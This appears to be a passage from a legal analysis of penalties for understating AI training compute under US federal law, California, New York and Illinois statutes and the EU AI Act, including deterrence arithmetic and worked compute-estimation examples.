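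Unlike the European Commission, BIS cannot punish anyone by itself. The Act puts all litigation under the attorney general, so BIS would have to persuade the Justice Department to prosecute, and the prosecutors would have to persuade a jury. A developer estimating p, the probability of punishment, should allow for both steps.

A developer that filed nothing might also have had a technical defence. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalise someone for ignoring an information request that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use a control number it already held. The defence doesn't protect people who file false information, as a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Weiss* (1990), a case about false Medicare claims.

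### Why a disputed estimate rarely leads to a conviction

The hardest element to prove is that the developer acted "willfully". The Supreme Court explained in *Bryan v. United States* (1998) that this usually means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A careless mistake, such as forgetting to count fine-tuning compute, is therefore not enough for a conviction. The same mistake could lead to a fine in the EU, which can penalize providers for negligence.

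A developer that ran 40,000 H100s for 90 days at 50% utilisation would have performed about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If it claimed 32% utilisation, its reported total would fall just under the 10^26 threshold. If the person who prepared the figure had seen the utilisation logs, which would show the true rate, a jury could infer that the understatement was deliberate.

The developer that split its training into two runs faces much less risk of conviction, because its figures are accurate and the dispute is about what the rule means. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it knew the two figures belonged together and left one out. An expert witness who honestly read the definition the developer's way could be enough for an acquittal. An internal message admitting that the totals should be added would greatly strengthen the prosecution's case. Without such evidence, prosecutors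 would be unlikely to bring charges for an offence with such a small penalty.

Misreported plans are even harder to prosecute, because developers often extend a training run when the results are good. If a developer expected 9 × 10^25 operations in April and reached 1.1 × 10^26 in September, it broke no law by not reporting the run in April. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the developer intended in April. They might have a stronger case over the July notice if the developer had decided on the extension by then.

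Another weakness of Section 705 is that its penalty clause does not mention false information. Prosecutors using it would argue that a developer that files a false report has failed to file the required report. That is a reasonable reading, but they would probably use the general false-statement law instead, because it explicitly covers the same conduct and carries a longer prison term.

### What remains of the federal duty

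President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. Commerce never issued a final version of the rule, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect.

Developers can still be prosecuted for lies told before the revocation, because section 706 of the Act allows prosecution for offences committed before an order or rule ended. The usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so a developer that wilfully gave false answers to the January 2024 survey could face charges until about early 2029. The administration that abandoned the survey has little reason to bring charges, but its successor takes office in January 2029.

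The survey power is still in force in early December 2026 but close to expiring. Congress let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to December 11. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), or September 3, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that he used another part of the Act on October 22 to support oil production.

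Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service, and will probably renew it again. Even if it does not, the survey power might continue, because section 705 gives it to the president while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The Act's expiry clause also covers section 705, which suggests that the power would end with the Act. A court would probably still apply the two-year extension, since the phrase would otherwise have no effect. The power would then last until December 2028.

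Commerce could therefore send developers a new compute survey without a new statute. It would first have to define the survey's purpose and confirm that no federal agency already had adequate data. BIS still surveys industry, and in November 2026 it and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. That survey probably relies on the same power.

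No federal rule currently requires developers to report training compute. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary, and the Associated Press describes its terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which is a duty to report compute.

### Lying to a federal agency

18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal agency. An individual faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 250,000 dollars, and a company faces a fine of up to 500,000 dollars. Each false statement can be a separate offence, so a company that filed false figures every quarter for two years could face eight charges and up to 4 million dollars in fines.

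A false statement can be a crime under section 1001 even if no law required the statement. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president, apparently so that they would find her for him. The Supreme Court held that section 1001 covered both lies. By the same reasoning, it covers a developer that volunteers a false compute figure to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements. But a developer is free to say nothing, because concealment is a crime under section 1001 only if there is a legal duty to disclose, and there is currently no such duty for compute.

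The figure must also be material, meaning that it could have influenced the agency's decision, even if it did not. A figure that puts a model below a reporting threshold easily meets this test. A developer that reported 1.2 × 10^26 when the true total was 1.5 × 10^26 could argue that the agency would have asked the same questions about the true figure. Prosecutors would reply that an agency might examine the largest models first, and a jury would decide whether the figure was material.

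Liability also depends on who receives the figure. A false number in a public report about a model, or in a report to a state government, is not normally a statement to a federal agency. The same is probably true of a false number given to an auditor under the White House accord, unless the developer knew the auditor would pass it to an agency.

Misleading but true statements are harder to punish in the US than in the EU, where the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a borrower disputing a debt had taken out three loans totaling $219,000 but told a loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The Supreme Court held that a law against false statements to influence certain lenders and federal agencies does not cover statements that are misleading but true. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide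 whether the statement was false in context. Section 1001 is a different law, but it does not mention misleading statements either. A developer that was asked for its total compute and gave only its pre-training compute would make much the same argument as Thompson. Prosecutors would have a good response if the agency had clearly asked for the total, because the number would then be a false answer.

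Forging the evidence carries a heavier maximum penalty than misstating the total. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who falsifies a record to influence a federal agency's handling of a matter faces up to 20 years in prison. The statute would cover an engineer who altered training logs to match a false figure.

### Fines of up to twice the gain

For all three offences in the table, 18 U.S.C. 3571(d) allows a court to exceed the fixed limits and fine an offender up to twice the gain from the offence or twice the loss it caused others, whichever is greater.

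| Offence | Conduct | Fixed limit on a company's fine | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705, Defense Production Act | Wilfully failing to give required information | 200,000 dollars | 1 year |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowingly and wilfully lying to a federal agency | 500,000 dollars | 5 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Falsifying records to influence a federal matter | 500,000 dollars | 20 years |

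If a false figure saved a developer $20 million, the maximum fine would rise to $40 million. The federal sentencing guidelines count cost savings as gain, so the money the developer saved by avoiding tests and delays should qualify.

Proving the gain would be difficult. Since *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury has had to find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum fine. Prosecutors would have to show what the developer would have spent, or how much later it would have released the model, if it had told the truth. The judge can also refuse to use the rule if calculating the gain would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. And when a false figure avoids only paperwork, as with the 2024 survey, the gain is small even when doubled.

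Even when the rule applies in full, it deters only if the chance of punishment is above 50%, because S equals 2G and deterrence requires p × S > G. At the 12.5% used in the earlier example, a maximum fine of 40 million dollars has an expected cost of 5 million, a quarter of the developer's gain. A fine based on loss could be larger if an undeclared model caused serious damage, but prosecutors would have to prove that the false figure caused the damage, not just that the model did.

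People who prepare or sign a false figure can go to prison for up to five years, which may matter more to them than any fine on their employer. The company also risks losing government business, because federal agencies can bar a contractor from new contracts after a conviction for false statements, generally for up to three years. That could cost a developer that sells heavily to the Pentagon more than the fine, but it wouldn't affect one with no federal customers.

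## State penalties in California, New York and Illinois

No federal reporting duty is in force, so the main US penalties come from state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Neither California nor New York requires developers to report their compute total, so a developer that understates it breaks their laws mainly by omitting documents that the true total would have required.

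### What California can punish

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes only large frontier developers. They risk a civil penalty if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a false statement that SB 53 bans, fail to report a critical safety incident, or fail to follow their own safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, so a competitor that discovers a false figure can do little more than report it.

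SB 53's four categories of violation do not include reporting a false compute figure. They also do not include giving a false answer to a state official's question, since the law has no counterpart to the EU's request for information. Suppose a large developer trained a model with 1.3 × 10^26 operations, put its total at 9 × 10^25, released the model and published nothing. To seek a penalty, the Attorney General would have to fit the case into one of the four categories.

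The violation that fits best is failing to publish required documents, because the law's definitions depend on the true compute total. The California Legislature defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whatever its developer announced or believed. The developer in the example therefore owed a transparency report and a safety framework, and it published neither. The Attorney General would not have to prove a lie, since the clause on missing documents mentions neither intent nor negligence. An honest miscount is also a violation, because the exception for good-faith mistakes covers only false statements, although a court would probably set a lower penalty for it.

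The case is weaker if the developer published the required information for another reason. SB 53 accepts a system card, the technical document that many developers release with a model, as a transparency report if it has the required contents. A developer that denies being covered but publishes such a card has therefore complied, even if it didn't intend to.

The ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and the developer's own framework, so it fits misreported compute less well. The Attorney General could argue that understating compute misleads the public about risk, because the legislature chose compute as its sign of danger. But the act defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A court would probably not treat a compute figure alone as a statement about that risk. It probably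 would if the developer drew a conclusion about risk from the figure, for example by announcing that its model is too small to need testing for catastrophic risk.

A developer that records a false compute figure could also be liable for breaking its own framework, and this is the only ground for liability that clearly covers false figures above the 10^26 threshold. For example, a framework might promise new safety tests whenever a model uses at least four times the training compute of the last model tested. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar rule, with an adjustment for better algorithms. If the last tested model used 4 × 10^25 operations and the new one used 1.7 × 10^26, the tests are due. A developer that recorded 1.5 × 10^26 and skipped them has broken its framework, even though both the true and false figures are above 10^26.

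Smaller companies face no penalty under the clause. If a frontier developer with yearly revenue of 400 million dollars broke the act, the Attorney General could use California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as unfair competition and allows penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation. The same company would risk a fine of 15 million euros in the EU.

The state may also discover a violation too late to sue. SB 53 sets no deadline of its own, but California's general limit for penalties owed to the state is one year, compared with five years for an EU fine. If the Attorney General learned of a hidden training run two years after the model's release, the state would have to persuade a court that the violation continues until the developer publishes the missing report.

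### Why California cut the maximum from 10 million dollars

An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of 10 million dollars. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cut to 1 million dollars among changes legislators made to address opposition concerns, but gives no separate reason for the new amount. Other listed changes raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from 100 million dollars to 500 million, added the good-faith exception, and dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030.

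At the time of the committee's September 2025 hearing, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had also recently lost an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30% for later ones. It covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have been at least 10 million dollars. Those penalties were for models that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a false compute figure alone would not have triggered them. In his veto message Newsom wrote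 that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". A year later he signed the new bill, whose maximum penalty equals 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it can penalise and 0.01% for one with revenue of 10 billion dollars.

The cut probably matters less for the largest developers than for the rest. A penalty of 10 million dollars, allowed under the earlier version, would have been only 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of 10 billion dollars, but almost 10% for a company with revenue just above 100 million.

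### How a court would count violations

The total depends on how many violations a court finds, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them. The natural method is to count each missing document as one violation. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has no other frontier models and keeps the model hidden for a year. It has committed two violations by failing to publish a framework and a transparency report. It may also have missed four quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which would bring the total to six violations and the maximum penalty to $6 million. But the act requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a developer that carried out no assessments could argue that it had nothing to send. Each substantially modified version that the developer released would add another missing transparency report.

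At the original maximum, the same six violations could have cost 60 million dollars. If the false figure had saved the developer 20 million, the expected penalty would have equaled the gain at about a 33% chance of punishment. With a penalty of 6 million dollars, even certain punishment costs less than the gain. But the gain from escaping SB 53 alone may be much smaller than 20 million, because the act mostly requires developers to publish what they do and lets them decide how much testing to do.

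A company that already publishes a framework for its other models risks less by concealing one more, because the clearest violation is a single missing transparency report, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million.

The Attorney General might argue that each day without a report is a separate violation, but legislators who want daily penalties usually write them into the law, as New York's did for registration. For false statements, the Attorney General could cite a consumer-law case, *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), in which the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person misled by door-to-door encyclopedia sellers. The maximum penalty in that case was $2,500 per violation. Under SB 53, the same method would allow a penalty of up to $1 billion for a false safety statement read by 1,000 people. A court would almost certainly count the statement once or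 reduce the total as an excessive fine.

### New York's penalties

New York copied most of California's scheme. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lists the same four headings and also applies only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General can sue, but private parties cannot.

In the New York State Senate's text of the amended act, the ban on false statements also matches California's almost word for word, including the good-faith exception. A compute figure alone is as hard to fit under this ban as under California's, so missing documents are the most likely ground for a penalty in New York too.

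New York also cut its penalties. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the act with SB 53. Her announcement, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. California's compromise with its bill's opponents therefore seems to have lowered New York's maximum too.

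It is unclear when a violation counts as a later one. Suppose a developer hides its only frontier model for a year and fails to send or publish seven documents: the six from the California example and New York's registration statement. The maximum penalty is 19 million dollars if every violation after the first counts as later, but 7 million if a violation counts as later only when a court has already penalised the company once. The developer would argue for the second reading, saying that higher penalties are meant for companies that ignored a warning. The text does not mention an earlier judgment, which favours the state.

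New York generally allows three years to sue over statutory penalties, so a developer that hid a training run would remain exposed to penalties for longer than in California.

### Registration in New York

Unlike California, New York requires large frontier developers to register. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and companies have until January 1, 2027 to register. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

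The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. If a company does not file one, or does not correct false information in it, DIGIT can impose a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day after notice and a hearing, and charge the company its unpaid share of the office's costs. A year's delay would cost 365,000 dollars. A developer with annual revenue of 10 billion dollars takes in 1,000 dollars about every three seconds. The daily penalty is in addition to any others under the act, so the Attorney General could also treat the missing statement as a failure to send a document and sue.

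The act does not require the statement to list the company's models, so a developer that has registered for one model need not disclose a second in it. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT can add reporting requirements by rule. It could therefore ask every registered developer for the training compute of each model without new legislation. A false figure would then count as false information in the statement and incur the daily penalty. Submitting it knowingly, with intent to defraud the state, could also be the crime of offering a false instrument for filing, which carries up to four years in prison.

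DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see who is missing. However, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against companies that fail to register would work. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions and why they think the law does or does not cover them. If a developer's compute figure later proves false, the Attorney General's lawyers will want to see that memorandum early in their investigation.

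The largest sum a developer could owe in New York may come from an older law. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business, and the state's highest court confirmed in *People v. Greenberg* (2016) that courts can also order defendants to give up their profits from it. The RAISE Act leaves remedies under existing law intact, so a developer that sold an undeclared model for two years might have to hand over some of those profits, which could far exceed the act's own maximum penalty. The state would have to show which profits came from the violation, and that would be difficult if the developer could lawfully have sold the same model after publishing a few documents.

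### Illinois and its audits

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's and says it also requires independent audits of safety compliance, which will be yearly from 2028. Neither The Paypers nor Infobae gives the penalties, so a company would need to check the statute to know whether Illinois copied the 1 million dollar maximum.

California and New York both considered audit requirements and dropped them. California's was planned for 2030. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Mondaq, but the amended text does not.

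An annual outside audit of a company's records could make a false compute figure harder to sustain. It works best against a developer that admits to having at least one covered model, because the auditor can ask why others are not on the list. A developer that claims to have none may never hire an auditor if Illinois, like California and New York, lets companies classify themselves.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
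|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Missing document, banned false statement, unreported incident, breach of own framework | The same four, plus failure to register or to correct a registration | Similar duties, plus audits |
| Reported item | Framework, transparency report, risk summaries, incidents; no compute figure | The same, plus company details; DIGIT could add compute | Similar, plus audit of compliance |
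| Mental state | None for missing documents; good-faith exception for statements | The same | Not given in press accounts |
| Maximum | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million per later violation; 1,000 dollars a day for registration | Not given in press accounts |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Not given in press accounts |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

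### Enforcement so far

SB 53's penalty clause appears untested. States have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering suits over AI agents that intruded into other companies' websites. But Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that attorneys general have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws in these cases.

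Consumer law can apply to a false technical figure if a company uses it to sell something. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces Technologies, which sells AI tools to hospitals, for advertising a severe error rate of less than one in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a fine. The same laws would be harder to apply to a false compute figure, because customers rarely choose a model for the number of operations used to train it.

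On November 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit of lawyers for AI cases, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. According to Legal 500, it is apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. The office was still hiring for it in late November. In September, the office had urged people who work at AI companies to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. That appeal may matter more than the new unit in cases of misreported compute.

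Attorneys general can also demand documents and compel testimony before they sue, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*. These general powers partly make up for SB 53's lack of a power to request information. An attorney general can demand the cloud bills for a suspected hidden training run, but first needs a reason to suspect it.

### Whether federal law will override the states

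Congress can override state AI laws, a power called preemption. President Trump has tried to counter them without a statute, through a December 2025 executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with burdensome ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that such an order lacks the preemptive weight of an act of Congress. Developers must therefore still comply with SB 53.

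The order named two grounds for the lawsuits, interstate commerce and free speech. The first looks weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California rule on pork even though most of the pigs were raised in other states. The free speech argument is stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is a similar demand for opinions on a disputed subject. Courts give states much more room to require plain facts about a company's product, such as a compute figure. A duty to report compute would therefore be easier to defend on free speech grounds than the current document requirements in SB 53 and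 the RAISE Act.

Congress is the larger threat to the state penalties. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In late November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) described the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard and reported that the majorities in the incoming Congress had promised federal legislation. A federal law might set heavier penalties than the states do, or remove the state penalties and put little in their place.

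The prospect of preemption lowers p, the chance of punishment, for a developer that is already hiding a training run. If p would otherwise be 12.5%, and the developer sees a 30% chance that Congress ends the state's case first, p falls to 8.75%. Congress could prevent this by letting states pursue violations that happened before the federal law took effect.

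## When a wrong estimate is excused: safe harbours for good faith

A developer can count its training compute carefully and still report the wrong total. Safe harbours protect developers from penalties for wrong figures if they meet stated conditions. They are meant to spare honest firms from fines for uncertainty they cannot remove, without letting dishonest firms pass off lies as miscalculations. The most specific safe harbour for training compute is the European Commission's 30% error margin, which protects developers less than it first appears to.

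### Why honest figures differ

Utilisation is a large source of error in compute estimates. Erben and colleagues report that language model training typically reaches between 20% and 60% of the chips' peak speed, so two developers with the same chips and the same dates could differ threefold in the compute they used. Developers can also enter the wrong figure, because the Commission's formula needs the share of peak speed, while standard monitoring tools usually show only the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while doing 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of, and a developer that entered 95% would report more than twice the compute it used.

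Assuming the wrong number format can cause another twofold error. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's peak speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. A developer that trained in 8-bit but used the chip's 16-bit speed in its calculation would therefore report about half the true total.

Failed runs are harder to classify. The Commission lets developers leave out exploratory experiments, and Erben and colleagues would also leave out abandoned branches of a run. Neither says whether to count the lost week when engineers rewind a run by a week and restart it with new settings. A developer could reasonably exclude that week because it did not affect the final parameters, but a developer that estimates compute from total chip-hours will include it. Ordinary breakdowns matter much less. Chips failed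 about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but this cut utilisation by only about 1%.

Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about the rules for synthetic data and combined models. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, whereas Erben and colleagues would exclude it if the data could be reused to train other models, though they concede that the AI Act's preamble suggests otherwise. The gap is wider for a model assembled from ten others that each took 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25, but the Commission's guidelines include the compute behind all the combined weights, giving 10^26.

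Fine-tuning now uses too much compute to ignore. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. A developer that reported only the pre-training compute for such a model would understate the total by about 20%, if it made no other errors. Even within the EU, one model can have two correct totals. For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, while for the 10^25 threshold it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

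### One run estimated both ways

The annex to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines sets out two methods for estimating training compute, one based on hardware and the other on architecture. It applies only one method to each of its eight example models, so a hypothetical run better shows how the two estimates can differ. Suppose a developer rents 6,000 H100 chips for 60 days. It pre-trains a model with 240 billion parameters on 6.6 trillion tokens, then uses the same chips to generate private training data and fine-tune the model.

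The hardware-based method is the formula C = N × L × H × U. If the chips averaged 39% of their peak speed, the total is

6,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.39 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. In a forward pass the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. In a backward pass the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. That is where the multiplier of six comes from, and for the pre-training it gives

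6 × (240 × 10^9) × (6.6 × 10^12) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

One method puts the run above the EU threshold and the other puts it below. The second calculation is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP lower because it covered only the pre-training tokens and left out data generation and fine-tuning. The developer could close the gap by repeating the calculation for each later phase, using about two operations per parameter per token for data generation, which needs no backward pass.

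The two methods can give different totals even when the developer has counted every phase. The multiplier of six ignores some of the work a language model does to relate the words in a text to each other, and that work grows with the length of the text. In Erben and colleagues' comparison for Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Measuring raw chip activity can instead give too high a total, because some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again. The measurement includes this repeated work, but the Commission excludes it.

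Erben and colleagues also reproduce a comparison by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, of 23 models for which both estimates were possible. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. The Commission permits both methods, but this difference is larger than the error it tolerates. A provider could therefore follow one approved method faithfully and still be outside the margin according to the other.

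### What the 30% margin covers

The European Commission lets providers use any method to estimate training compute if the estimate is accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". Providers use their own "best judgement" to decide whether an estimate meets this standard.

The guidelines' 30% margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not of the true total. If a provider reports R, the true total may lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. A report can therefore be at most 23% below the true total (1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.77) or 43% above it (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the lowest figure the guidelines allow is about 0.92 × 10^25, whereas a 30% margin on the true total would allow 0.84 × 10^25.

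The reference to best judgement matters even more than the percentage, because the test is whether the provider honestly and sensibly believed its estimate was within 30%. A provider that believed this meets the test even if the estimate later turns out to have been 50% out, but one that knew the true total and reported 10% less fails, although the error is small.

The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, their method of estimation and the uncertainties involved. It does not say how long they must keep these records, and the passage does not expressly make the margin of error conditional on them. But a provider without records would struggle to show what its best judgement was.

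### A model reported 21% too low

In the hypothetical run, the true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider's figure is 0.95 × 10^25. The provider would not file that figure, since it is below the threshold, but might record it in the model's documentation or give it in reply to a request. The shortfall is 21% of the true total and 26% of the reported one. The margin is measured against the reported figure, so the shortfall is within it. For this report, the margin covers true totals up to 1.235 × 10^25 FLOP.

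Whether the error is excused depends on how it happened. Suppose that before the run the provider expected 31% utilisation and so estimated 0.95 × 10^25. Utilisation was then higher than planned, and the provider used the spare capacity to train on more text for the full 60 days. The estimate was reasonable when the provider made it, so the margin should protect it.

The same number is much harder to defend if the provider reached it by leaving out fine-tuning and private synthetic data. The Commission has told providers to count both, so leaving them out makes the calculation incomplete, which is different from misjudging a quantity. The margin gives no protection to a provider that calculated 1.2 × 10^25 and reported 0.95 × 10^25. The three cases look identical from outside, and the Commission would need the provider's internal records to tell them apart. A lie that stays inside the margin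 is therefore harder to prove than a larger one, which lowers p, the probability of punishment.

The provider must notify in all three cases, because the margin for estimates does not raise the 10^25 threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, and a provider with a low estimate must still monitor usage. In the mistaken forecast case, the model crosses the threshold on about day 50, so the latest possible deadline is day 64. But if the provider's logs show a steady 39% by day 10, a simple projection already gives 1.2 × 10^25, and the provider should notify by about day 24.

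A provider that misses the deadline because its honest forecast was too low has still broken the duty to notify, but the Commission can fine it only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The provider's notes on uncertainty could be evidence of that. An estimate of 0.95 × 10^25 with a 30% margin runs from about 0.67 to 1.24 × 10^25, which includes the threshold. The Commission wants a notification when a provider can reasonably foresee that crossing is reasonably likely, so a provider whose notes recorded a substantial chance of crossing would have difficulty explaining why it didn't notify. Once it knows that the true total is over the threshold, continuing not to notify is deliberate.

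Even when a provider's wrong estimate is excused, the heavier duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment the model meets the condition, whether or not the provider has noticed. A provider that is unsure of its estimate would do better to tell the AI Office during training, as the office encourages.

### Whether the margin binds the courts

The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. The court could decide that the Act requires a more accurate figure, or that a 30% margin of error is too generous when the error hides a model from supervision.

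The guidelines do restrict the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a price-fixing cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons consistent with equal treatment. A provider that met the margin's conditions could rely on this ruling if the Commission tried to fine it anyway. The provider would also have a good argument that following the Commission's published method is not negligent.

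*Expedia* (2012) concerned a notice in which the Commission had promised not to pursue agreements between firms with small market shares. The Court of Justice held that the notice limited the Commission's discretion but did not bind national authorities or courts. Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for model providers, but a customer or an injured person might sue a provider in a national court. The Commission's guidelines state that they do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability, so the margin of error they allow would be weak protection in such a case.

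The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The guidelines are easier to change than the Act, since the Commission can amend or withdraw them, so a provider should check that it has the current text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, and Mayer Brown's summary gives the same 10^23 threshold as they do, so the later dates are probably mistakes.

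### Margins, good faith and mental states

California's SB 53 excuses some false statements without setting a numerical margin of error. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions, so sincere belief in a careless calculation would not be enough. The exception doesn't help a developer that published nothing, because it covers only false statements. The law applies to anyone who has "used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so a developer's status depends on its honest forecast before the run and on the actual total afterwards.

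The requirement of a guilty mental state is part of the offence, so the authority has to prove negligence or wilfulness, whereas a developer that relies on an exception would probably have to prove that it qualifies. The table shows how each protection applies to four developers, assuming the law would otherwise punish the false figure.

| What the developer did | 30% margin as a bare number | 30% margin as the Commission words it | Good faith and reasonable | Fine only for negligence or intent | Punishment only if wilful |
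|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated carefully, 21% too low | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Estimated carefully with a new training method, 40% too low | Not protected | Protected if it believed it was within 30% | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Forgot to count fine-tuning, 15% too low | Protected | Doubtful | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Knew the total and reported 21% less | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

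A fixed error margin with no other condition is the only one of these rules that protects a developer who lies, as long as the false figure falls within the margin. It can also penalise a careful developer whose estimate is far off because its training method is new, while excusing a forgetful one whose error is small. Its advantage is certainty, because nobody has to investigate what an engineer believed, and a developer can tell before it reports how much error the law will accept.

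Requiring good faith and reasonableness produces better results in the table, but a developer cannot know in advance whether a court will find a 25% error reasonable. Large companies can pay lawyers and experts to argue that it is, while a small one may not be able to. A negligence rule gives the same results for these four developers and leaves the burden of proof with the authority. Under either rule, professional advice may not be enough to excuse an error. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a competition fine just because its lawyers had wrongly told it that its conduct was lawful. A provider whose lawyers wrongly advise it to leave out synthetic data may not be excused either.

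Requiring proof of wilfulness makes sense when the punishment is prison, but it is a poor fit for a duty to count compute, because a developer that never checks its figure is safer from penalties than one that checks and finds a problem.

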